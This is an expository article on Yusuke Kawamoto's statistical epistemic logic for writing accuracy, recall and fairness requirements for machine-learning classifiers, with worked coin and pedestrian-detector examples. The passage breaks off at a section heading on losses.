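# Epistemic specification of statistical machine learning: stating what a learned model is supposed to know and checking it

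## Why learned models are hard to specify, and what a logic of knowledge offers

Epistemic specification states requirements for machine-learning systems in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do that engineers can check it against. Circuits, communication protocols and ordinary programs often have one, but a model that learned its behaviour from examples usually doesn't. Its developers instead have a set of examples with the right answers and a score for how often the model reproduces those answers. Yusuke Kawamoto, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, proposed writing the requirements for such models as logical formulas, first in *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) and then at greater length in *An Epistemic Approach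 to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020).

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which are functions that assign one of a fixed set of labels to each input. Kawamoto's running example is a classifier in an autonomous car that takes a photograph and returns a label for whether a pedestrian is crossing the road. Developers fit the classifier to one collection of labelled photographs, the training data, and then measure its performance on another, the test dataset. Both are finite samples from the population, the true distribution of photographs that such cars will ever take. Developers can inspect only these samples, although they want to make a claim about the whole population.

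### What a specification is

A program that sorts a list of numbers has a short and complete specification. Each number in the output must be no larger than the one after it, and every number must occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification. Anyone can check whether an output is correct by comparing it with the input, without knowing the right answer beforehand or how the program works.

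A specification generally has a precondition P on the input x and a postcondition Q that relates x to the output y, and it requires that for all x and y, if P(x) then Q(x, y). *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes the task of traditional formal methods as showing that a model M of a system satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P. If M is a program whose parallel parts use locks and P is "free of deadlock", a proof assures every user that the program will never freeze with each part waiting for another. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) adds a model of the environment. A verification tool needs a property to check. Given the system, the environment and the property, it returns either "yes", sometimes with a proof, or "no" with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property.

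A learned model can still have a precise specification. Some developers have trained neural networks to sort, and *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai et al., 2018) observes that the specifications for this use resemble those of traditional program verification. A learned sorter may be much harder to verify than a handwritten one, since its millions of numerical weights have little structure that a proof can use, but it is clear what sorting correctly means. The pedestrian detector lacks such a clear definition of correctness because of its task, not because it is learned.

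### Why "detects pedestrians" has no such definition

Suppose an engineer copies the pattern: for every image x, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" if and only if x shows a pedestrian. The sentence has a perfectly good logical shape. She can evaluate its first half by running the classifier. The second half, "x shows a pedestrian", has no mathematical content to evaluate. An image is a grid of numbers, and nobody has a formula over those numbers that comes out true exactly when the grid shows a pedestrian. (If she had one, she could install it in the car and skip the training.)

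Kawamoto concedes that some atomic formulas, the smallest statements from which a logic's other statements are built, have no mathematical definition and need experimental techniques. One example is whether an image shows a panda. Seshia and colleagues raised the same issue about a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and judged that writing specifications for learned components is "hard, perhaps even impossible" when the task involves some version of the Turing test.

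They advised specifying the whole vehicle instead. For an emergency braking system, Seshia, Desai and colleagues require that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to any object exceeds a fixed minimum. The formula is exact, and it has no term for what a pedestrian looks like. Such a requirement is surely worth having for a car, but the team that builds the classifier still needs to know what the classifier must do. The same group had derived constraints on a network's inputs from a vehicle-level requirement, but they describe these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, which falls short of a specification for the network. In other applications, such as approving or refusing loans, the network can be the whole system, which leaves nothing larger to specify.

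In practice, developers replace the missing statement with the judgement of a reference labeller, the person or rule whose label counts as correct. Kawamoto calls this labeller H. Formally, he assumes a function that scores how well each label suits an input, and H returns the label with the highest score. Informally, H may stand for a human who looks at the picture. "The image x shows a pedestrian" then becomes "H labels x as a pedestrian", which is true or false of every image.

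The substitution makes "correct" mean "in agreement with H". If a labeller overlooks people in dark clothing, a classifier that detects them counts as wrong. The substitution also means that testers can check the classifier only on images that H has labelled, whereas they can check a sorting program on any list.

An engineer would call a sorting program broken if it failed on one list in twenty, but nobody expects a detector to agree with its labeller on every photograph. The requirement for a classifier therefore has to be an error rate over some collection of inputs, such as at most 5%. Kawamoto points out that for a finite test dataset, a program can check such a formula in time proportional to the number of examples, which is what practitioners call testing. He models the population as an infinite dataset, for which no such check exists in general, so the tester has to infer the population's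 error rate from a finite sample.

### From a list of properties to a language for them

Seshia, Desai and colleagues surveyed the properties that research on neural networks had explicitly or implicitly required. Several of these properties need no labeller because they compare the network's outputs with each other. For example, monotonicity requires that if two loan applicants differ only in income, the network should not approve the one with the lower income and refuse the other. Formally, for all inputs x₁ and x₂, if x₁ ranks at or below x₂, then f(x₁) ranks at or below f(x₂), where f is the network. Another such property is semantic invariance, for example that the answer to "is there a car in this image?" stays the same when the car moves across the frame. One version of robustness requires similar outputs for any two inputs that are close together.

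These properties have exact definitions because none of them depends on whether the model's outputs are correct. For the same reason, they cannot serve as a correctness requirement. A classifier that answers "no pedestrian" to every photograph is monotone, invariant under every shift and maximally robust. It also satisfies demographic parity, the listed fairness property that requires each output to have the same probability whatever a person's sensitive attributes. But it is not accurate, and the catalogue has no separate entry for accuracy.

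Kawamoto describes the catalogue as mostly informal, which is a little harsh, since it gives formulas for robustness, invariance and monotonicity. But it describes fairness and the assumptions about the distribution of inputs only in words, and its formulas share no common language, so it takes fresh work to see whether one property implies another. Kawamoto wanted to supply that language. His central idea is to use formulas for the logical structure of a requirement (and, not, given that, with probability at least so much) and to put the statistics, meaning the datasets and the distances between them, in the model in which one interprets the formulas. As far as he knew in 2019, nobody had used logical formulas to express the statistical properties of machine learning before.

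In both papers, the author cautions that the work contains no method for checking, guaranteeing or improving a model's performance. The panda problem also remains, because the formulas treat "shows a panda" as a symbol whose truth value H supplies. But the formulas confine the undefined part of the requirement to one marked place, so the rest can be studied with ordinary mathematics.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

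Epistemic logic is over half a century old, and its standard semantics rests on possible worlds, which are ways things might be. Suppose a deck holds one red card and one black card. Ann draws a card and looks at it while Bob watches from across the table. There are two possible worlds, one in which Ann holds red and one in which she holds black. Each player has an accessibility relation, which links a world to the worlds that the player cannot rule out from it. If Ann holds red, she can rule out black, so her relation links the red world only to itself. Bob can rule out neither, so his relation links each world to both.

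For the knowledge operator K, "K φ" is true at a world w when φ is true in every world accessible from w. At the red world, Ann knows "Ann holds red" because it is true in the only world accessible to her. Bob does not know it, because the black world is also accessible to him and the statement is false there. He does know that Ann holds red or black, which is true in both worlds. He also knows that Ann knows the colour of her card, though he does not know it himself, because in the red world she knows that she holds red and in the black world she knows that she holds black. The operator P, short for "not K not", expresses what a player considers possible.

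Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over which general laws K should obey, and three of them matter most here. Axiom T is that whatever someone knows is true. Axiom 4 is that someone who knows a thing knows that she knows it. Axiom 5 is that someone who does not know a thing knows that she does not know it. The axioms match properties of the accessibility relation, as *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) sets out:

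| Axiom | In symbols | What the accessibility relation must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| T | K φ → φ | every world is accessible from itself |
| 4 | K φ → K K φ | if v is accessible from u, and w from v, then w is accessible from u |
| 5 | ¬K φ → K ¬K φ | if v and w are both accessible from u, then w is accessible from v |

The logic S5 has all three. Its accessibility relations are equivalence relations, so they sort the worlds into groups, and the observer can tell which group she is in but cannot distinguish the worlds within it. The card game has this structure. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) notes that S5 has typically been the model of knowledge, and *A Logic of Expertise* (2021) calls it an "ideal" form. An S5 knower is ideal in that she knows every logical consequence of what she knows, and whenever she does not know something, she knows that she does not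 know it. Belief is weaker than knowledge. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, belief keeps the two laws of introspection, 4 and 5, but new information may overturn it.

Axioms 4 and 5 can fail when observation is imprecise. Suppose a kitchen scale cannot separate weights one gram apart, and the possible worlds are 10, 11 and 12 grams. If the true weight is 10 grams, the cook can rule out 12, so she knows that the weight is at most 11. If the true weight were 11, she could not rule out 12 and would not know this. The 11-gram world is accessible from the 10-gram world, so at 10 grams she does not know that she knows the weight is at most 11, and axiom 4 fails. Axiom 5 also fails, because at 11 grams she lacks this knowledge but cannot rule out the 10-gram world, in which she has it, so she does not know that she lacks it. Axiom T still holds because a world is never distinguishable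 from itself. Statistical data are imprecise in the same way, and Kawamoto (2019), in *Statistical Epistemic Logic*, found that axioms 4 and 5 may fail in StatEL, his logic whose possible worlds are probability distributions, whenever the observer's resolution is limited.

Security researchers used epistemic logic well before anyone applied it to machine learning, because many security requirements concern what somebody can find out. Kawamoto cites work on anonymity and the logic of Burrows, Abadi and Needham, which is used to analyze authentication in cryptographic protocols, where each party needs grounds for concluding who is at the other end. Ann's message is anonymous if an eavesdropper who has seen all the traffic still has an accessible world in which somebody else sent it, written ¬K(Ann sent it). A list of the program's permitted outputs cannot directly express this requirement,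 which concerns the relation between what happened and what an observer can tell. A requirement on a classifier has a similar form when a tester sees a sample and wants to draw a conclusion about a population. She may assert φ of the population if φ is true of every population that her data do not rule out.

### What a statistical test rules out

Data usually rule out a possibility only to some degree, unlike looking at a card, which rules out the other colour for good. Statisticians have a standard procedure for deciding when that degree is high enough. Kawamoto introduces it with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 in one world, where it is fair, and 0.4 in the other, where it is biased. He assigns no probabilities to the worlds themselves because he wants the logic to cover having no idea which coin is being tossed, which is different from believing that the two are equally likely.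 He wants this partly because a tester rarely has a probability for what an attacker will do.

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the test may reject, which in this example is that the coin is fair. The tester first fixes a significance level, commonly 0.05 or 0.01. She then flips the coin, counts the heads, and computes the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one she observed. She rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at most the significance level. This limits how often she rejects a true null hypothesis. With a level of 0.05, a fair coin leads to rejection in at most 5% of experiments.

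The p-value depends on the size of the sample, even when the proportion of heads stays the same. Suppose the coin lands heads in 40% of the flips. A fair coin gives a result at least as uneven as four heads in ten flips about 75% of the time, so the p-value is 0.75 and the tester has learned almost nothing. With 40 heads in 100 flips, the p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 200 heads in 500 flips, it is about 1 in 100,000, and she rejects the null hypothesis.

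The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, although it is commonly read that way. To compute that probability, the tester would need a probability for each kind of coin before the first flip, which she lacks. A failure to reject is also not evidence of fairness, another common misreading, because four heads in ten flips are compatible with both the fair coin and the biased one. In epistemic terms, both worlds remain accessible, so the tester knows neither that the coin is fair nor that it is biased.

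The same reasoning gives a confidence bound. The tester takes each possible probability of heads as her null hypothesis and rejects it at the 0.05 level if a count as low as 200 in 500 would be too rare under it. The values she doesn't reject are those below about 0.44, which is her upper 95% confidence bound. The guarantee applies to the method, meaning that if she repeated the experiment many times and computed a new bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true value.

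The surviving values behave like accessible worlds. "Heads has a probability below 0.44" is true in all of them, so it has the form of something the tester knows. But it is not knowledge in the sense of axiom T, because it can be false. In up to one experiment in twenty, an unlucky sample leads her to discard the true value, and her conclusion is false. The conclusion also fails if the flips influenced one another, since the calculation assumes that they did not. "Statistical belief" is a better term for such conclusions. A classifier's test works the same way, with each labelled photograph counting as a flip and each error as heads.

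### Whose knowledge

In the card game it is clear who the knowers are, but the literature on machine learning is less careful about whom the operator K describes. In *Statistical Epistemic Logic*, the label attached to K stands for "agents and/or statistical tests". In the 2019 paper on machine learning it typically stands for statistical tests and their thresholds, and in the 2020 paper for operations and tests on datasets. Kawamoto reads the formula as "we know φ", given our capability of observation. Because a test, unlike a person, cannot know something, the notation needs an interpretation, and there are at least three candidates for the knower.

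The tester has a finished classifier's answers on a labelled dataset and must decide what they justify her in asserting about the classifier. Kawamoto's "we" is best read as the tester. His formal model takes the classifier as a given function from inputs to labels and leaves out its training.

The analyst runs a statistical procedure and asks whether it supports its conclusion, which includes asking whether the test's assumptions hold for her data. If she compared twenty versions of the classifier and reported the one with the smallest p-value, the 5% cap on false alarms no longer applies to her report, even if every calculation was right. Belief Hoare logic, a system for reasoning about programs that run hypothesis tests, is about the analyst's beliefs. The tester and the analyst are often the same person, who can succeed in one role while failing in the other.

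The remaining candidate is the model itself. People say that a network "knows" there is a pedestrian ahead, or that a chatbot "knows" the capital of Peru. The formulas above do not express this sense of "knows". Whether it is a meaningful sense depends on whether we require the model to give the right answer, to keep doing so when the question changes slightly, or to signal when it is unsure.

A tester and a model can each have knowledge that the other lacks. A tester with two thousand labelled photographs of snowy roads may have excellent grounds for claiming that a classifier misses a fifth of the pedestrians in them, even though the classifier assigns 99% confidence to each of its mistakes. Another classifier might flag exactly the photographs it gets wrong, but a tester who has recorded only its average accuracy would not know that it can.

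## A logic whose possible worlds are datasets

StatEL expresses the tester's reasoning about samples and populations in a logic where each possible world is a dataset. A world specifies how often each combination of values occurs in the data, rather than a single fact like the colour of Ann's card in the card game.

### Rows, datasets and formulas

The smallest unit in the model is a state, which corresponds to one row of data. Suppose a dataset has a row for each of 100 photographs and two columns, light (day or night) and quality (sharp or blurred). Kawamoto calls such columns measurement variables. A state assigns each variable one value, for example night and blurred, and a world assigns each state a probability. If 8 of the 100 photographs are blurred night shots, the world assigns that state a probability of 0.08, the chance of drawing such a row at random.

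In 2019 Kawamoto defined a world directly as a probability distribution over a finite set of states. In the 2020 paper, Kawamoto started instead from a multiset, which can contain the same row several times, and got the probabilities by counting. In both versions only the proportions affect whether a formula is true. A dataset with 4 heads in 10 flips therefore satisfies the same formulas as one with 200 heads in 500, although the larger one is far stronger evidence against a fair coin. The sample size enters the logic through the operator K instead.

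StatEL has two layers of formulas. Static formulas combine atomic formulas, such as "night" and "blurred", using "not" and "and", and each is true or false of a single row. Epistemic formulas describe a whole world. The basic one is P_I ψ, where ψ is a static formula and I is a set of numbers between 0 and 1. It is true at a world when a row drawn at random from that world satisfies ψ with a probability in I. (This P_I is unrelated to the P for what an observer considers possible, which this section writes as ¬K¬.) If 20 of the 100 photographs are blurred, then P_≤0.25 blurred is true. Its negation, ¬P_≤0.25 blurred, is equivalent to P_>0.25 blurred, and P_≤0.25 blurred is itself equivalent to P_≥0.75 sharp.

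The conditioning operator ⊃ expresses requirements about part of a dataset. To evaluate ψ ⊃ φ at a world w, one deletes every row that does not satisfy ψ, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and evaluates φ at the resulting world w|ψ. Each remaining state s has probability w(s)/w(ψ) in w|ψ, where w(ψ) is the total probability of the rows that satisfy ψ.

The ordinary "if … then" of logic would give different results. Suppose 10 of the 100 photographs are night shots and 2 of those are sharp. Then night ⊃ P_0.2 sharp is true, because a fifth of the night shots are sharp. But in ordinary logic "if night, then sharp" means "not night, or sharp", which is true of the 90 daytime photographs as well as the 2 sharp night shots. A developer who used it would report 92%, even though the camera fails on four out of five night shots.

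If a dataset has no night shots, w|ψ is undefined and the formula is false, whatever φ is. This is a sensible choice for a specification, since a dataset with no night shots cannot show that a camera works at night. In 2020, Kawamoto mistakenly proposed ψ ⊃ ⊥ (where ⊥ is the formula that is always false) to express that no row satisfies ψ. Under his definition, ψ ⊃ ⊥ is false at every world. For a finite dataset, P_0 ψ expresses the intended condition.

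The 2020 paper also presents ⊃ as one of a family of operators that move from one dataset to another. For any transformation T, such as a procedure for cleaning data, Δ_T φ is true of a dataset when φ is true of the transformed one. Deleting rows is one such transformation. K also leads from one world to others, but usually to many at once.

### Why no world has a probability

The logic assigns probabilities to the rows inside a world but not to the worlds themselves, so it can represent an attacker, whose choice of inputs has no known distribution.

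If each world had a probability, the choice of probabilities would strongly affect the conclusion. For example, 40 heads in 100 flips is about 7.5 times as likely with the biased coin (0.4) as with the fair one. Someone who began by thinking the two coins equally likely should now give the fair coin a probability of about 12%, while someone who began 99% sure of a fair coin should still be about 93% sure. Both have updated correctly on the same data, so a logic that built in either starting point would largely determine the answer in advance.

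Most earlier logics of probability did assign such numbers. Joseph Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* distinguishes two approaches. The first puts probabilities on the domain, the set of individuals under discussion, and suits statistical statements such as "a randomly chosen bird probably flies." The second puts them on possible worlds and suits degrees of belief, such as a probability above 0.9 that Tweety, a particular bird, flies. The paper also shows that the two combine easily.

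Kawamoto describes his semantics as different from both approaches because it puts probabilities on the states inside each world. In practice it seems close to the domain approach, since drawing a row at random from a dataset is much like drawing a bird at random from all birds. The real difference is that StatEL uses an accessibility relation between worlds instead of putting probabilities on them. Adversaries were already part of this literature, since *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries* (Halpern and Tuttle, 1993) had combined the three subjects of its title a quarter of a century earlier. Kawamoto mainly adds a way to represent sample size and statistical significance in the model.

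The drawback is that K can express only the worst case. If φ fails in a single accessible world, the observer does not know φ, however implausible that world is, because the model does not represent how plausible each world is.

### Knowledge up to a threshold

StatEL determines which worlds are accessible by measuring how much their data would differ. It uses a divergence D, a function that takes two distributions and returns a non-negative number that is zero only when they are identical. A metric is a divergence that also gives the same number in both directions (symmetry) and never makes going through a third distribution shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). Many measures that statisticians use are divergences but not metrics.

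Kawamoto fixes one variable x that the observer can see and a threshold ε. World w′ is accessible from world w when

D(σ_w(x) ‖ σ_w′(x)) ≤ ε,

where σ_w(x) is the distribution of x in w. K_ε is the knowledge operator for this relation. A smaller ε means a sharper observer, who can rule out more worlds and so knows more.

Setting ε = 0, which Kawamoto describes as an unlimited capability of observation, makes observation unlimited only for x. An observer who sees only whether each photograph shows day or night may know the exact share of night shots, but she cannot rule out a world with the same share in which every photograph is blurred.

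K is also much harder to check than the other operators. A program can evaluate P_I and ⊃ by going through one dataset, but to evaluate K, it has to consider every accessible world. Kawamoto notes that this is not feasible when the model has many of them.

### The coin in numbers

For hypothesis testing, Kawamoto uses Pearson's χ² divergence. For two distributions μ and μ′ over a set of outcomes y,

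D(μ ‖ μ′) = Σ (μ′(y) − μ(y))² / μ(y),

where the sum runs over the outcomes that have a positive probability under μ. Let μ be the fair coin and μ′ the coin that lands heads with probability 0.4. Heads and tails each contribute 0.1²/0.5 = 0.02, so the divergence is 0.04.

The χ² statistic is this divergence D multiplied by the number of flips n, and the test rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic exceeds a critical value. A coin has one degree of freedom, because the share of heads fixes the share of tails, so the critical value at the 5% level is 3.84. The test therefore rejects when n × D > 3.84, or equivalently when D > 3.84/n. Kawamoto sets ε to the critical value divided by n, which is how the logic takes account of sample size.

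With 50 flips, the threshold is 3.84/50 = 0.077. The divergence of 0.04 is smaller, so the biased coin is accessible from the fair one, and someone flipping a fair coin does not know that it is fair. With 500 flips, the threshold is 0.0077 and the biased coin is no longer accessible. The threshold falls to 0.04 at 96 flips, and K_ε P_0.5 heads is true in the world with the fair coin from the 97th flip onward.

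That last formula is true only because Kawamoto assumes for this example that the coin is one of these two. Without that assumption, no finite sample could give the observer exact knowledge of a probability. His general definition allows every distribution over the states as a world, so some very slightly biased coin is always accessible. (Ruling out a probability of 0.499 would take about 960,000 flips.) In that larger model, after 500 flips of a fair coin, the observer knows that the probability of heads lies between 0.456 and 0.544. This is the usual 95% margin of error, and it seems like a better example of what K_ε can express.

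Kawamoto's 2019 paper wrongly says that raising the confidence level lowers the critical value and so makes the observer better at distinguishing worlds. For the χ² test, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% raises the critical value from 3.84 to 6.63. The threshold ε rises with it, so the two coins become distinguishable only at 166 flips. This makes intuitive sense, because someone who demands stronger evidence before claiming to know something will claim to know less. The copy of the paper on Kawamoto's institute's website contains the same error. None of his theorems depends on it, because they are about ε and do not mention the critical value.

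### What the threshold leaves out

The logic switches from "cannot distinguish" to "can distinguish" between 96 and 97 flips. A real test has no such switching point, because a coin with a 0.4 probability of heads won't always land heads in exactly 40% of flips. Whether the tester rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair therefore depends on her sample. The table compares StatEL's result with the power of a χ² test at the 5% level, which is the probability that the test detects the bias. The powers are exact binomial probabilities.

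| Flips | Threshold (3.84/n) | Biased coin accessible from the fair one? | Power of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.077 | yes | about 34% |
| 96 | 0.040 | yes, barely | about 51% |
| 200 | 0.019 | no | about 83% |
| 500 | 0.0077 | no | about 99.5% |

With 96 flips, the test rejects the fair coin if there are at most 38 heads. The biased coin gives 38.4 heads on average, so the test misses the bias about half the time. A tester who used StatEL to plan her experiment would stop at 97 flips, believing she could tell the coins apart, but her chance of missing the bias would be about the same. She needs about 194 flips for an 80% chance of detecting it.

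The reason is that K compares the two coins' true distributions, as if the tester could observe them directly and merely had blurry vision. The sample size determines how blurry her vision is. But an actual sample is also noisy, and StatEL contains nothing that corresponds to an unlucky one. (The χ² test is itself an approximation, incidentally. For 40 heads in 100 flips it gives a p-value of 0.046, where the exact calculation gives 0.057, so the two methods disagree about whether to reject.)

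Another of Kawamoto's constructions is closer to an actual experiment. The real world w_real holds the data the experimenter collected, such as the results of a medical treatment. The ideal world w_ideal holds a dataset synthesized from the null hypothesis, such as the results expected from a placebo. A formula φ_syn means "this is the synthesized dataset" and is true only at w_ideal. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, w_ideal is not accessible from w_real, so the experimenter knows ¬φ_syn, which is written K ¬φ_syn. If the test does not reject, w_ideal is accessible and she does not know ¬φ_syn. She does not know φ_syn either, because w_real, where φ_syn is false, is always accessible from itself. So in this logic a failure to reject correctly does not count as evidence for the null hypothesis.

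This construction reproduces the test's decision, but after a rejection the experimenter knows only ¬φ_syn, which means that her data are not the synthesized data. That was true before she ran the test. Suppose the treatment has no effect and she rejects the null hypothesis because of an unlucky sample. K ¬φ_syn is still true, and her false conclusion that the treatment works cannot be expressed because none of the formulas are about the treatment. The medical example therefore cannot represent a false alarm, which is the error that a significance level limits. The coin example cannot either, because its formulas are about the coin but it has no sample.

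The definition has another, smaller problem. Pearson's test divides by the frequencies expected under the null hypothesis, but the definition of accessibility from w_real to w_ideal divides by the observed ones. This occasionally changes the verdict. With 38 heads in 95 flips, Pearson's statistic is 3.80, which is too small to reject a fair coin, but Kawamoto's version gives 3.96, which is large enough. Swapping the two arguments of D would fix this.

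StatEL fits some questions about privacy better. Kawamoto calls a set of statements statistically secret, for a given significance level and sample size, if the observer must consider all of them possible whenever any one of them is true. By this definition, the coin's bias is secret from anyone who sees only 50 flips, which is too weak a standard because such an observer would detect the bias about one time in three. The logic suits differential privacy much better. This is a standard guarantee for publishing statistics about a database without revealing whether any one person's record is in it. The publisher adds random noise so that databases that differ in one record produce similar outputs.

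For this purpose Kawamoto replaces χ² with the max divergence, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two databases give to the same set of outputs. Suppose each person in a survey answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise. A recorded "yes" is then 3 times as likely if the person's true answer is "yes" as if it is "no", so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The requirement becomes a formula: if the database is d, then for every database d′ that differs from it in one record, ¬K_ε ¬(the database is d′). Comparing whole distributions is not a limitation here, because the publisher chose the noise and knows its distribution exactly.

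### Which laws of knowledge hold

Some laws hold in StatEL for every divergence and every ε. The observer knows every logical consequence of what she knows. Axiom T holds because a world's divergence from itself is zero, so every world is accessible from itself. Kawamoto also proves that an observer with a smaller ε knows everything that an observer with a larger ε knows. So at the same significance level, whatever a tester knows from 100 flips she would also know from 1,000.

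If D is symmetric, another law holds: when φ is true, the observer knows that φ is possible. The χ² divergence is not symmetric. It is 0.04 from the fair coin to the biased one, but 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.6 = 0.0417 from the biased coin to the fair one. With 93 to 96 flips the threshold lies between the two, so the biased coin is accessible from the fair one but not the other way round. If the coin is fair, the observer cannot rule out the biased coin, but if it were biased, she could rule out the fair one. So although she is flipping a fair coin, she does not know that a fair coin is possible.

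Axioms 4 and 5, the laws of introspection, can fail whenever ε is above 0, as they did for the kitchen scale. With a metric, Kawamoto can say how much is left of axiom 4:

K_{ε+ε′} φ → K_ε K_ε′ φ.

For coins, a simple metric is the difference between the probabilities of heads. Suppose every probability is a possible world and ε is 0.05. If the true probability is 0.42, the observer can rule out everything above 0.47, so she knows that the probability is below 0.5. But she does not know that she knows it, because at 0.47 she could not rule out 0.52. If the true probability is 0.39, she does know that she knows it, because two steps of 0.05 reach only 0.49. Each further "knows that" requires another 0.05 of distance from the boundary. A similar argument gives a weakened axiom 5: if φ is possible for an observer with threshold ε, then an observer with threshold ε′ knows that φ is possible at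 threshold ε + ε′.

These two results use the triangle inequality, which the χ² divergence violates. The divergence is 0.01 between coins with probabilities 0.50 and 0.45, and 0.0101 between 0.45 and 0.40, but 0.04 between 0.50 and 0.40. In a model with just these three coins and a threshold of 0.011, an observer with the fair coin can reach 0.40 in two steps, but could not reach it in one step even with twice the threshold. The weakened axiom 4 therefore fails. The χ² divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between the coins, so a second "knows that" requires about four times the threshold instead of twice. Kawamoto's results for metrics thus do not apply to the χ² test, his main statistical example, though they do apply to the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

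When ε is 0, two worlds are accessible from each other exactly when x has the same distribution in both, and all the axioms of S5 hold. Since ε is the critical value divided by n, it would reach 0 only with an infinite sample. Kawamoto calls the operator "knowledge" in this ideal case and tends to use "belief" for the others. "Belief" is a little misleading, because belief in the usual sense keeps axioms 4 and 5 and gives up T. With a positive ε, StatEL keeps T and gives up 4 and 5, so its observer is never wrong but may be unsure what she knows.

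Kawamoto proves that his laws hold but leaves a full axiomatization to future work, so some valid formulas may not follow from these laws. Halpern found that his own logics have no complete axiomatization in general, though he gave complete systems for special cases.

### The comparison with margins for error

The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued against axiom 4 on grounds unrelated to statistical tests. In his example, someone judges the height of a distant tree by eye. She cannot judge it to the inch, so if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, she does not know that it is not i inches tall. She knows this about her eyesight, and she also knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By axiom 4, she knows that she knows the tree is not 0 inches tall. But if the tree were 1 inch tall, she would not know that it is not 0 inches tall, so she can conclude that it is not 1 inch tall. The same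 reasoning then rules out 2 inches, 3 inches, and eventually the tree's actual height, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false. Williamson rejects axiom 4. Others might instead deny that she knows the limits of her eyesight so exactly, or that she knows everything that follows from what she knows.

StatEL with a metric has the same structure, with ε as the margin, but it isn't independent support for Williamson. He argues that human knowledge requires a margin for error, whereas Kawamoto builds the margin into the definition of K, from which the failure of axiom 4 follows mathematically. The tester can also make her margin as small as she likes by collecting more data, which someone looking at a tree usually cannot do.

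Giving up axiom 4 leads to what Wójcik (2025), in *From Potential to Actual Knowledge*, calls the problem of improbable knowledge, in which somebody can know a proposition although her evidence makes it very unlikely that she knows it. Wójcik traces this to accessibility relations in which one can reach a world in two steps but not in one. In a mild version with the coins, the true probability of heads is 0.40 and ε is 0.05, so the observer knows that the probability is at most 0.45. If she considers every value between 0.35 and 0.45 equally likely, her evidence gives only a 50% chance that she knows this, because she would know it only if the true value were at most 0.40.

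StatEL avoids the paradox because it has no formula for "the probability that the tester knows φ". Its worlds have no probabilities, and P_I applies only to static formulas. This restriction keeps the logic from contradicting the tester's intuitions, but she also cannot use it to ask how likely her experiment is to give her the knowledge she wants.

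## Writing accuracy and fairness requirements as formulas

To state requirements for a classifier in StatEL, Kawamoto represents each example as a row with three values: an input x, the label y from the reference labeller H, and the label ŷ from the classifier C. A test dataset of 1,000 photographs is then a world, w_test, with 1,000 such rows. The classifier is the same in every world, and only the data vary.

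Most requirements need just two atomic formulas. Kawamoto writes them as ψ_ℓ(x), which is true of a row when C gives the input the label ℓ, and h_ℓ(x), which is true when H does. For the pedestrian detector, we use names that are easier to read. *Alarm* is true of a photograph if C detects a pedestrian in it, and *ped* is true if H does.

### One table and six measures

Suppose the detector gives these results on the test dataset:

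| | H sees a pedestrian | H sees none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 190 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 190/(190 + 40), or the probability that H sees a pedestrian given that C detects one. The conditioning operator ⊃ computes this by deleting the 770 rows without an alarm; *ped* is true of 190 of the 230 that remain. A precision of at least 0.8 is written alarm ⊃ P_≥0.8 ped, which is true here. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, and its formula swaps the two parts, ped ⊃ P_I alarm. Accuracy needs no condition because it counts correct answers over the whole dataset. Its formula is P_I (alarm ↔ ped), where ↔ is true of a row when both sides are true or both are false.

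| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | P_I ped | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | P_I (alarm ↔ ped) | 0.95 |
| Recall | ped ⊃ P_I alarm | 0.95 |
| Specificity | ¬ped ⊃ P_I ¬alarm | 0.95 |
| Precision | alarm ⊃ P_I ped | 0.826 |
| Negative predictive value | ¬alarm ⊃ P_I ¬ped | 0.987 |

A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.80 on these photographs and a recall of 0. Its precision would be 0 divided by 0. Since ⊃ makes a formula false when no rows are left, this detector would fail a precision requirement instead of passing it by default.

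Precision also depends on how common pedestrians are. Suppose the same detector keeps its recall and specificity of 0.95 on a road where only 2% of photographs show a pedestrian. In 1,000 photographs, it would raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones, a precision of 0.28. Because a precision requirement is partly a requirement on the dataset, there is good reason to state the world at which one evaluates it.

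### Requirements for part of the data

Suppose 60 of the 200 pedestrians appear in photographs of snowy roads, and the detector finds 55 of them. Kawamoto would write a requirement for snow as

snowy ⊃ (ped ⊃ P_>0.9 alarm).

Selecting the snowy photographs, and then those with a pedestrian, gives a recall of 55/60 = 0.917. On the other photographs, the detector finds 135 of 140 pedestrians, a recall of 0.964. The overall recall of 0.95 does not show that the detector misses pedestrians more than twice as often in snow.

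Kawamoto requires a recall above 0.9 in several situations by joining one such formula for each situation with "and". The detector passes the snow requirement by one pedestrian, since finding 54 of the 60 would give a recall of exactly 0.9. Whether 60 pedestrians can support a claim about snowy roads in general is a matter of statistical inference. If the list includes night driving, the whole conjunction is false unless the test data include at least one photograph of a pedestrian at night. A single pedestrian is enough to meet the night requirement if the detector finds them, because its recall is then 1.

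### Losses and transformed data

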